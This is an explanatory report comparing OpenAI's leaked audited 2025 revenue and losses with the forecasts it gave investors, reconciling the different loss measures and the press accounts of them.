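# How OpenAI's 2025 revenue and losses compared with its own forecasts

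## What leaked in June 2026, and what had investors been told before?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, according to Gizmodo. In late 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish its accounts the way a listed company does. It does have to raise a lot of money. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, report that it completed one round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

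Anyone who invests in a loss-making company at such a price is paying mostly for future sales. OpenAI therefore shows prospective investors confidential projections of its revenue, spending and losses for each of the coming years. A company raising money has an incentive to project fast revenue growth. Its main reason for restraint is that it will soon ask many of the same investors for more money. Reporters obtained several of OpenAI's projections for 2025, but for a long time nobody outside the company and its investors had audited results to compare them with.

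### How the accounts came out

In OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of a few sentences dated 8 June, the company disclosed that it had taken a first step towards a stock-market listing. An S-1 is the document, accounts included, that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," OpenAI wrote. A confidential filing gives the regulator a look at the accounts before anyone else has one. The Statesman's *Why OpenAI is losing billions while planning the world’s biggest IPO* describes the procedure: company and regulator settle any problems in private, and the S-1 need not become public until 15 days before the roadshow, the tour on which executives pitch the shares to large investors. (The Statesman dates the filing to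 22 May. OpenAI itself said only "recently".)

A leak followed within a week. On 15 June Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and harsh critic of OpenAI's finances, published the main lines of the company's income statements for 2024 and 2025. They showed 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) described the source as "audited financial documents viewed by this publication" but did not say whether those documents were part of the S-1.

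Zitron added that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents, and the newspaper ran its own report at about the same time. Accounts differ on how it verified them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), an independent journalist shared the numbers with the newspaper, and unidentified people familiar with the matter confirmed them. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives the same account. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked*, says that both Zitron and the Financial Times obtained copies. Bloomberg Law's account is more specific and safer to assume. If it is right, one journalist saw the documents, and people with their own knowledge of the numbers confirmed them to the Financial Times. That is weaker evidence than two newsrooms reading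 the same documents, but much stronger than a single anonymous leak.

There are two more reasons to trust the figures. The lines that Zitron published add up, to within rounding, for both years, so a copying error in any one of them is unlikely. The revenue figure also weakens Zitron's own case. Zitron had earlier used leaked figures from Microsoft's cloud business to accuse OpenAI of grossly overstating its sales, and the blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* argues that the audited revenue demolishes that accusation. Zitron is therefore unlikely to have inflated the revenue. This second reason does not apply to the losses, because Zitron had been predicting large ones all along. Confidence in the loss figures has to rest mainly on their confirmation by the Financial Times's sources.

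When accounts are audited, an outside accounting firm examines the company's records and gives its opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no material misstatement, meaning no error big enough to change a reader's judgement. In the usual European wording, Deloitte wrote that the 2024 accounts of one European subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland (2025), give "a true and fair view" of the company's assets, liabilities, financial position and profit. American auditors use slightly different wording that means much the same. Such an opinion gives reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and does not cover the health of the business or any forecast that management has given investors.

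The public does not have the complete accounts or their notes, only what reporters wrote about them. Zitron listed selected lines and named no auditor. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it leaves one discrepancy unexplained. Zitron reported a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of certain investors' rights, while the Financial Times, as summarised by the Energy Mag, reported an accounting charge of roughly $30 billion tied to the same rights. Zitron's figure includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so the two figures may well cover different things. The notes would probably show whether they do.

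Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was inclined to reserve judgement on figures known only from a leak, and expected the final versions to appear within months, with the listing. That timing now looks optimistic. Chief executive Sam Altman said in September that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and president Greg Brockman said in November that he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The leaked figures may therefore remain the best available for some time. Finance chief Sarah Friar gave a modest reassurance about them in April, before the leak, when she told the Associated Press that OpenAI already measured its revenue the way a listed company would have to report it (Fortune,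 2026). The revenue and the operating loss are solid enough to test a forecast against, but figures below the operating loss on the income statement need more care.

### The forecasts investors saw

Three sets of projections for 2025 reached the press, and each takes its name here from the time when OpenAI made or circulated it.

The autumn 2024 forecasts come from documents that OpenAI showed potential investors during the funding round that closed that October at $6.6 billion. The New York Times saw the documents, and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper. Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*, summarised the Times report and noted that the broadcaster CNBC had separately confirmed the annual revenue and loss forecasts. Of the three sets of forecasts, this one is the best test of OpenAI's foresight, because the company made it about three months before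 2025 began.

The early 2025 forecasts date from OpenAI's next funding round, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Outsiders know them mainly through The Information, a subscription technology news site. When OpenAI made these forecasts, it had its full results for 2024 and perhaps figures for the first weeks of 2025.

OpenAI shared the summer 2025 forecasts with investors partway through the year. The Wall Street Journal obtained the documents and reported on them that November, and Smith (2025) relayed their contents in the Fortune article *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. (Fortune used generative AI to help write the first draft, which an editor then checked, so the article is a less direct source for fine details.) The timing matters a lot when judging the forecasts' accuracy, because a company that forecasts its annual sales in July or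 August has already booked about half of them, and its subscribers mostly renew from month to month. A small error at that point shows that the company can track its current sales, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can forecast a year ahead.

A fourth document, from another OpenAI investor briefing in February 2026, is easy to confuse with these. The briefing was mainly about the future, and Ghaffary and Lipschultz mention its plans for spending on AI infrastructure up to 2030. It also gave the company's own version of how 2025 had gone, four months before anyone outside could compare it with audited accounts. It is useful as a statement of 2025 results on the company's preferred measures, but not as a forecast, because the year was already over.

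Ghaffary and Lipschultz refer to reports that OpenAI had missed some internal goals for revenue and user growth. Companies often set such goals high to push their staff, so missing one does not show that investors received a bad forecast.

In each of the three cases, the press reported a few numbers from a longer document, usually without their definitions. The missing definitions are the main difficulty in judging the forecasts.

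### What the numbers measure

A hypothetical company sells $100 of a chatbot service in a year, spends $150 in cash, and pays its staff another $40 in shares. The shares, known as stock compensation, count as an expense in the accounts because they leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the company, but no money leaves the bank. The company therefore has an operating loss of $90 and a cash burn of $50. Both numbers are correct, and people call either of them "the loss" in conversation.

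Two more assumptions produce every other measure. First, the company spends $60 of the cash on delivering the service. For an AI company, most of this goes on inference, the computing that runs a finished model for users, as distinct from training, the computing that builds the model. Second, the company once raised money by selling convertible interests, which are rights that can later turn into a stake in the company. OpenAI's investors held rights of this kind before its restructuring in late 2025. According to the Energy Mag, US accounting rules treated them as liabilities, so each rise in OpenAI's valuation increased what it owed on paper. If the invented company's interests rise in value from $200 to $260 over the year, it must book a loss of $60, although it has paid nobody anything.

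| Measure | Definition | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales recognised in the accounts over a period | $100 |
| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service | 40% |
| Operating loss | All costs of running the business, including pay in shares, minus revenue | $90 |
| Cash burn | Cash used up in the period, before new money from investors | $50 |
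| Fair-value charge | Non-cash loss when convertible interests or warrants rise in value | $60 |
| Net loss | Operating loss plus the fair-value charge, interest and other items (here none) | $150 |
| Net loss attributable to the company | Net loss after removing the part that other owners bear (here $50) | $100 |

The table simplifies a few things. Cash burn also depends on when a company pays its bills and how much it spends on equipment, a cost that reaches the income statement gradually over the years the equipment is used. Some computing uses no cash, and the Energy Mag lists Microsoft computing credits among OpenAI's non-cash items, along with stock compensation. Besides the official gross margin, OpenAI also quotes an "adjusted" one that it defines itself.

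Revenue can also be reported in two ways. Suppose the invented company's sales are $5 a month from January to April, $8 a month from May to August and $12 a month for the rest of the year. Its revenue for the year is $100, but in December it can truthfully announce annualised revenue of $144, which is its latest month multiplied by twelve. The gap is wider when a company grows faster. According to the Energy Mag, OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month by the end of 2025, or $24 billion annualised, nearly twice the revenue it recorded for the year. Even careful writers mix the two measures. Garfinkle compares OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 with an annualised figure from mid-2026 for Anthropic, its closest rival, which makes Anthropic look further ahead than a comparison over the same months would.

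The mixing of measures is worse for losses. The 2024 loss in the documents the New York Times saw excluded pay in shares, so it was neither an operating loss nor a net loss as the table defines them. Smith calls the summer 2025 projection a "net loss", but the number is projected spending minus projected sales, with no sign of a fair-value charge. It is also unclear whether the spending includes pay in shares. Comparing either figure with the net loss in the leaked accounts makes the forecast look absurd, regardless of how good it was.

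The later comparisons express each miss as a forecast error, which is the result minus the forecast, divided by the forecast. If the invented company had predicted revenue of $80, its error would be +25%, meaning that it took in more than it forecast. For a loss, a positive error means that the company lost more than it had planned. Suppose it told investors to expect a loss of $50, meaning cash burn, and then burned exactly $50. Compared with the operating loss of $90, that forecast has an error of +80%, and compared with the net loss of $150, the error is +200%. The forecast was exactly right, and both errors come entirely from comparing it with a different measure of loss. Every comparison below therefore has to match a forecast with a result measured in the same way.

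## What do the 2025 accounts show?

Zitron published OpenAI's income statement for 2024 and 2025 line by line. The table shows each line's amount in billions of dollars, its growth, and its size relative to 2025 revenue.

| Line | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5-fold | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8-fold | 57% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5-fold | 147% |
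| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2-fold | 44% |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7-fold | 12% |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7-fold | 260% |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4-fold | 160% |

Revenue grew faster than total costs, but the operating loss still more than doubled. This was possible because costs in 2024 were already more than three times revenue. Each extra dollar of revenue in 2025 came with about $2.30 of extra costs.

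OpenAI spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025, so it lost $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. Edwards mistakenly gave the loss figures as spending. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) correctly gives the operating loss as 237% of revenue in 2024 and 160% in 2025. It calls the improvement slight, which seems an understatement for a fall of about a third.

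Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering the service. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes the increase in this cost mainly to inference, which is plausible because OpenAI's main product runs on rented computers. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after this cost, was 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024.

That margin may be higher than it would be if the cost of serving free users were fully counted. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, and a company can treat the computing for them as a marketing expense rather than a cost of revenue. The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem when it estimated OpenAI's finances from outside. In March, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) lowered the sales and marketing estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* after taking out the inference costs of free users. It is not public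 how much of that computing the audited $5.73 billion includes.

Research and development was by far the largest cost, and exceeded revenue by almost half. US accounting rules generally make a company charge research to the year in which it happens, so a model that OpenAI trained in 2025 and sells in 2026 worsens the 2025 result, and its only further cost in 2026 is running it. This gives some support to an argument, which Sevilla and colleagues trace to Altman and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI models are profitable even though the companies that make them are not. OpenAI's 2025 accounts do not fully support the argument, because the company would still have had an operating loss of $1.73 billion without any research and development. A defender could fairly reply that this loss includes pay in shares and a lot of marketing aimed at future customers.

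### Microsoft's part of the costs

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and its largest known supplier of computing. Of the $34 billion in costs, $17.2 billion were expenses to Microsoft. Zitron reported Microsoft's share of each cost line, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Line | Expenses to Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's total for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 55% |
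| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 17.2 | 51% |

Zitron believes the research and development part is most likely the cost of training models. Sales and marketing may not include most of the computing for free users. If it did, Microsoft's part of that line in the table would probably be well above $0.53 billion, unless OpenAI bought the computing elsewhere.

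OpenAI probably paid Microsoft a good deal less cash in 2025 than the $17.2 billion it recorded as expenses. At the end of the year it still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, plus about $80 million in smaller items. It also covered some of its computing with credits from Microsoft, which use no cash. However, OpenAI may also have paid off bills from 2024 during the year, which would add to the cash it paid.

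Zitron also reported that two of OpenAI's investors paid it money in 2025, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, but he did not say what the payments were for. If all of it counted as revenue, the two investors supplied about 9% of OpenAI's sales that year. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, compares the arrangement with others in the AI industry, such as those around the chipmaker Nvidia, in which an investor is also a supplier or customer. Sales to investors are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unrelated customers.

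### From the operating loss to the net loss

Three different 2025 losses from the same accounts appeared in the news: $20.92 billion, $60.35 billion and $38.53 billion. The steps between them, in billions of dollars, are these:

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Fair-value charge | not listed | +41.55 |
| Interest and other items | +0.06 | −2.12 |
| Net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 |
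| Part borne by noncontrolling members | −3.74 | −17.87 |
| Part borne by redeemable noncontrolling interests | not listed | −3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Zitron did not publish the amounts for interest and other items, but they can be calculated from the surrounding lines. The $2.12 billion of net income from these items in 2025 is surprisingly large. At an interest rate of 4%, OpenAI would have needed about $53 billion in the bank all year to earn that much, and it had less than that even at the end of the year, so the total probably includes other gains.

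The fair-value charge comes from OpenAI's old corporate structure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company completed its restructuring in October 2025. Until then, its investors held convertible interests, which counted as a debt that grew with the company's valuation. A higher valuation therefore increased OpenAI's net loss, which would not have happened if the investors had held ordinary shares.

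OpenAI's old structure turned a higher valuation into an accounting loss of more than $41 billion. Zitron wrote that the conversion to a for-profit company led to the charge, and Quartz (2026) also tied it to the conversion, which could suggest that the restructuring itself cost that much. In fact, the restructuring should have stopped such losses for any interests that became ordinary shares. The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the charge was unlikely to recur.

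The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that the net loss for the first quarter of 2026 included another paper charge, of $12.4 billion, from revaluing investor rights. Either some of the old rights survived the restructuring or OpenAI has since issued new ones. These rights may include warrants. OpenAI's future net losses will probably include more such charges.

The last steps in the table divide the net loss among owners without removing any costs. OpenAI's accounts combine the parent company with businesses that it controls but does not fully own. If a parent owns 60% of a subsidiary that loses $100, the combined accounts include the whole $100 and then assign $40 of it to the subsidiary's other owners. This lowers the book value of those owners' stake, but they don't pay the $40. "Redeemable" interests are ones that the company may have to buy back. Zitron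 described the step as removing costs and said that it was unclear what it meant. Cape Fear Advisors call the two amounts accounting allocations, which is the ordinary reading.

Other owners bore 42% of the net loss in 2024 and 36% in 2025. That share depends on who owned each part of the group, which the restructuring changed during 2025, so the attributable loss is a poor basis for comparing the two years. The attributable loss rose nearly eightfold, as headlines reported, while the operating loss rose 2.4-fold.

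Excluding the $41.55 billion charge, OpenAI's net loss was $18.80 billion, slightly smaller than its operating loss because of interest and other income. This figure is calculated from the full net loss of $60.35 billion because other owners bore part of the charge. Subtracting the whole charge from the $38.53 billion attributable loss would wrongly suggest that OpenAI would otherwise have made a profit of $3 billion.

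This may also partly explain the gap between Zitron's $41.55 billion and the roughly $30 billion that the Financial Times reported. The newspaper's source was explaining why the attributable loss had risen by about $34 billion, and only OpenAI's own share of the charge counts toward that increase. If other owners bore the same proportion of the charge as of the whole net loss, OpenAI's share was about $26.5 billion. That is closer to $30 billion but does not match it, and warrants may also account for some of the difference.

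### The adjusted loss of about $8 billion

OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, but the newspaper's anonymous source put the loss at $8 billion after excluding the fair-value charge and other non-cash expenses, such as stock compensation and the Microsoft computing credits. The article does not show the calculation. Reducing the loss from $18.80 billion to $8 billion requires removing almost $11 billion of non-cash expenses, a large amount but one that is consistent with what shareholders had already heard about the first half of 2025. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, reported that some of the company's largest expenses in those six months were non-cash, including stock payments to employees.

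*Credit Where Credit Is Due* describes the $8 billion as the loss without the fair-value charge and does not mention the other deductions. Subtracting the charge of roughly $30 billion from the $38.53 billion loss does give a similar figure, about $8.5 billion, but the difference leaves only half a billion dollars for a full year of stock compensation and computing credits. The Decoder reports that stock compensation had more than doubled to over $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it was probably around $1 billion in the first quarter of 2025 alone.

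The blog post also concludes that the loss grew by roughly 60% from 2024 and that the operating loss is shrinking. The 60% figure compares the adjusted loss for 2025 with the attributable net loss for 2024, which is a different measure. The operating loss grew by $12 billion and shrank only relative to revenue.

OpenAI's adjusted loss is easy to mistake for its cash burn, because both were about $8 billion in 2025. *OpenAI’s Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses* mistakenly calls the adjusted loss "out-of-pocket cash burn". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, calls the same $8 billion the operating loss, which understates the operating loss by almost $13 billion.

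Cash burn, unlike the adjusted loss, depends on when OpenAI pays its bills. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. Any part of that due in cash adds to the adjusted loss for 2025 but not to cash burn for the year. When customers pay in advance, their payments reduce cash burn before they count as revenue.

OpenAI's cash burn and adjusted operating loss were nearly equal in 2025, but this looks like a coincidence because they were far apart soon afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash, while its adjusted operating loss was about $6.95 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* calculates that loss from the margin in its title.

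"Adjusted" may not mean the same thing in the quarterly and annual figures. The Decoder gives the operating loss for that quarter as $9.3 billion. Subtracting the $2.3 billion of stock compensation leaves $7 billion, almost exactly the adjusted figure, so there seems to be little room for any deduction for computing credits. The $8 billion figure for 2025 did exclude credits, so the two figures are probably different measures and not a trend.

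### Cash at the end of the year

OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, according to Zitron. That implies roughly $25 billion in cash, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* and Analytics Insight's *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO* both give about $40 billion for the same date.

Short-term investments very probably explain the gap. The $40 billion covers cash and marketable securities, which are investments such as government bonds that a company can sell quickly. A balance sheet normally lists these securities separately from cash, so about $15 billion of them would reconcile the two figures. No report gives the split, so this is an inference, but a company that has just raised far more than it can spend at once would probably keep some of the money in bonds. The $40 billion figure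 is better for judging how long OpenAI could have carried on without new funding.

That leaves only about $10 billion for everything else OpenAI owned, which is little for one of the world's largest users of computing, but the company rents nearly all the computing it uses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, relays The Information's report that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities at 31 March 2026, and that its capital spending was only $46 million in the quarter. OpenAI had also made about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing, that do not count as debt. Such commitments generally become expenses only as the supplier delivers. The 2025 losses therefore include none of the computing that OpenAI had promised to buy but not yet received, and the small balance sheet does not mean that expenses will be small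 when those bills arrive.

### Which loss answers which question?

The operating loss of $20.92 billion is the best single measure of whether OpenAI's business covers its costs. It includes stock compensation, which is a real cost to the existing owners, and excludes changes in the value of investors' claims. Cash burn, read together with the $40 billion of cash and securities, is the right measure of how soon the company will need more money.

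The adjusted loss is more useful for checking a forecast that left out the same items than for judging the business. Computing credits run out, and OpenAI then has to pay cash for the same computing. The full net loss of $60.35 billion is useful mainly for reconciling the accounts, and the $38.53 billion for working out how much of that loss fell on OpenAI's own owners. Zitron led with the $38.53 billion and called it "astronomical", but that figure is a misleading description of how the business performed in 2025.

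## How close were the revenue forecasts?

OpenAI raised its forecast of 2025 revenue twice, and the audited result still came in slightly above the highest version.

The autumn 2024 forecast was $11.6 billion. It became public in late September 2024, when Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, described investor documents seen by the New York Times. The early 2025 forecast was $12.7 billion, which Bloomberg reported in March 2025 from a single unnamed source, according to Quartz. By the summer OpenAI expected about $13 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes this as roughly $300 million more than the earlier forecast, which is consistent with Bloomberg's figure.

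OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, $1.47 billion (12.7%) more than the $11.6 billion it had forecast to investors in autumn 2024.

| Forecast | First report | Forecast of 2025 revenue | Forecast error | Share of 2025 revenue already booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | New York Times, September 2024 | $11.6 billion | +12.7% | None |
| Early 2025 | Bloomberg, March 2025 | $12.7 billion | +2.9% | At most about 16% |
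| Summer 2025 | The Information, summer 2025 | About $13 billion | +0.5% | A third to a half |

The last column is an estimate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Half-Year Revenue Jumps 16% to $4.3 Billion* reports revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, which is a third of the year's total. (The 16% in the title compares the first half of 2025 with all of 2024.) Sales were growing, so the first quarter probably brought in less than half of the $4.3 billion, or at most about 16% of the year's revenue. If monthly revenue kept growing at an even pace, OpenAI had booked about half of the year's total by the end of August.

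A stricter test counts only the revenue that OpenAI still had to predict. If it made the summer 2025 forecast at the end of June, it needed another $8.7 billion to reach $13 billion, and it took in $8.77 billion, an error of +0.8%. If it made the forecast at the end of August, the error on the remaining months was still only about +1%. The same test raises the early 2025 error from +2.9% to about +3.5% if OpenAI made that forecast as late as the end of March. Revenue already booked therefore explains little of the forecasts' accuracy. OpenAI probably benefited more from knowing how many subscribers it had and how fast that number was rising.

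The error of +0.5% is slightly more precise than the evidence allows, though the difference is unimportant. A forecast of "about $13 billion" could have meant anything from $12.95 billion to $13.05 billion, which would put the error between +0.2% and +0.9%.

The autumn 2024 forecast was much harder to make. The latest monthly revenue that the New York Times reported from the documents was $300 million, for August 2024. To reach the forecast $11.6 billion, OpenAI had to average $967 million a month in 2025. Its August revenue had more than tripled in a year, so it was in effect telling investors that this pace would continue. Revenue grew even faster than forecast in 2025, 3.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold. It rose by $9.37 billion, 19% more than the $7.9 billion increase OpenAI had forecast.

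OpenAI closed $1.1 billion of the $1.47 billion gap when it raised its forecast in early 2025 and another $0.3 billion when it raised it again in the summer, which left $70 million. The first increase is slightly puzzling because 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, as OpenAI had expected in September. Quartz attributed the increase to strong sales of AI software. The forecasts for individual products suggest another reason.

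### ChatGPT, agents and the API

The early and summer 2025 forecasts both divide revenue among three products. ChatGPT earns money from subscriptions. Other companies pay to use the API, or application programming interface, to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* gives the early 2025 figures, again from The Information. All the product figures below are approximate and in billions of dollars.

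| Product | Early 2025 forecast | Summer 2025 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| API | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agents | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 12.7 | 13 | +0.3 |

Within a few months, OpenAI had raised its ChatGPT revenue forecast by a quarter and cut its agents forecast by two-thirds. The total barely moved because the two changes were about the same size in dollars. By the summer, an investor who had bought into OpenAI early in 2025 for its agents had good reason to be disappointed, even though the company was on course to beat its revenue forecast.

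The agents forecast may have depended heavily on one customer. According to The Decoder, SoftBank was planning to invest $3 billion a year in OpenAI's agent products, as much as OpenAI expected to earn from agents in all of 2025. The match suggests that SoftBank's planned spending made up most of the agents forecast, although OpenAI presumably hoped for other buyers too, since it planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for individual agents. SoftBank's spending would also help explain why OpenAI raised its total forecast by $1.1 billion after a year in which sales had gone as expected. This is an inference, because the press never reported a product split for the autumn 2024 forecast.

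Some of the summer revision may reflect revenue that changed labels, rather than two large mistakes that happened to cancel out. ChatGPT and agents together come to about $11 billion in both forecasts, and OpenAI was planning to build Operator, an early agent, more deeply into ChatGPT. OpenAI could reasonably count revenue from a subscriber who uses ChatGPT to run an agent under either heading. Relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole change, though, because SoftBank paid OpenAI only $867 million in 2025, far short of $3 billion. ChatGPT subscribers probably made up some of the difference.

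No breakdown of OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue by product is public. Zitron's leaked figures show revenue only as a single total. When Altman announced that the API had added about $1 billion of annualised revenue in one month, The Decoder noted that the API's share of total revenue was still unclear.

Two partial figures allow a rough estimate of 2025 revenue by source. An OpenAI executive told a Goldman Sachs conference in 2025 that about 70% of the company's business came from consumers and 30% from enterprise customers, according to Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. If that split held for the whole year, consumers brought in about $9.1 billion and enterprises $3.9 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts 2025 revenue from ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for companies) and other business sales at $2 billion, and lists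 the API separately. Subtracting that $2 billion from the enterprise total leaves about $1.9 billion for the API and anything else.

By this estimate, API revenue was close to its forecast of $2 billion. ChatGPT, including its business versions, brought in about $11 billion, which matches the forecast for ChatGPT and agents combined. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 70% was a round number the executive gave before the year ended, and a change of five percentage points would move $650 million from one side of the split to the other. It is also unclear which product SoftBank's payments belong to.

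Even the 2024 figures for ChatGPT vary. The documents reported by The New York Times projected $2.7 billion in ChatGPT revenue that year, while The Decoder's two tables of OpenAI's forecasts show about $3.5 billion and $3 billion. The estimate for 2025 can therefore show that ChatGPT brought in most of the money and that agents never became a $3 billion business, but it cannot be used to calculate a forecast error for each product.

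### Did OpenAI beat its target by $3 billion, beat it by $100 million, or miss it?

All three versions appeared in the press between February and April 2026, although hardly anyone disputed that revenue had been about $13 billion.

The largest reported margin over a forecast comes from a Reuters report of 20 February 2026 by Babu and Rooprai, which followed an earlier CNBC report. Their source said that OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion had beaten a projection of $10 billion, and that the company had spent $8 billion against a target of $9 billion. "Spent" must mean cash burn here, because total costs were $34 billion. According to The Decoder, The Information reported at about the same time that revenue of $13.1 billion had beaten OpenAI's own forecast by $100 million.

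The Information's version, in which revenue beat the forecast by $100 million, fits the other evidence. With revenue of $13.1 billion, it implies a forecast of $13 billion. That matches the summer 2025 forecast and the figure of roughly $13 billion that the executive gave publicly at the Goldman Sachs conference. Using the audited revenue of $13.07 billion, the beat shrinks to about $70 million. If the forecast had been $10 billion, revenue would have been 31% above it, but no forecast for 2025 that low is known to have gone to investors. The lowest known was $11.6 billion, from autumn 2024.

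The source of the $10 billion revenue target can only be inferred. The $9 billion target for cash burn matches the summer 2025 forecast rather than the early 2025 forecast of about $7 billion. But the summer revenue forecast was $13 billion, so the two targets in the Reuters report may come from different plans. The $10 billion could, for example, come from an older or deliberately cautious internal budget that investors never saw.

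Alternatively, both numbers could come from the summer 2025 forecast if someone confused the ChatGPT line with the total. OpenAI expected almost $10 billion from ChatGPT that year, and comparing this with the whole company's revenue would produce the beat that Reuters reported. This explanation is simple because it requires only one document and one mistake, but there is no direct evidence for it. In any case, the incorrect $10 billion figure persisted. After the accounts leaked in June, Quartz cited The Next Web, a technology news site, as saying that revenue had exceeded an internal target of $10 billion.

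Ynet News' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO* summarises a late April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its 2025 revenue target for ChatGPT and its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of the year. Growth had reportedly slowed towards the end of 2025, partly because Google and Anthropic were winning customers. Other outlets did not mention that the revenue target was for ChatGPT. City AM's *OpenAI-linked shares plummet after it fails to hit growth targets* says the company missed "its annual revenue target", which seems to contradict The Information's report.

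The more specific version is probably right, and OpenAI could still have slightly beaten its overall revenue forecast. It could have missed a ChatGPT target while the API or sales to large customers made up the shortfall. If the ChatGPT line in the summer forecast covered only consumers, the rough estimate above puts that revenue at about $9.1 billion, short of the almost $10 billion forecast. The missed target could equally have been a more ambitious one that OpenAI set for its own staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026), OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said that the company was "firing on all cylinders", neither of which disputes a particular number.

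### The $20 billion figure

In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Friar confirmed this in a January 2026 blog post, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* summarises. She put annualised revenue at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Her wording makes these figures easy to mistake for each year's actual revenue, which in 2024 was $3.7 billion.

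Reports that OpenAI missed its 2025 target by 35% mistakenly compare its revenue for the whole year, $13.07 billion, with Altman's forecast of at least $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of December. That forecast was correct. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, citing The Information, gives $21.4 billion for the end of the year. The forecast was not difficult, since Altman made it less than two months ahead and gave only a minimum.

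OpenAI's annualised revenue figures are consistent with its audited accounts. Annualised revenue rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $21.4 billion a year later, or from $500 million to about $1.78 billion a month. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 11% a month. Revenue growing at that rate would total $12.8 billion for 2025, within about 2% of the audited $13.07 billion, and $4.4 billion for the first half, close to the $4.3 billion that OpenAI reported to its shareholders. If OpenAI had inflated its annualised figures, they would be unlikely to fit the audited accounts this well.

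The calculation also suggests that the Energy Mag's figure of about $2 billion a month for the end of 2025 was rounded up.

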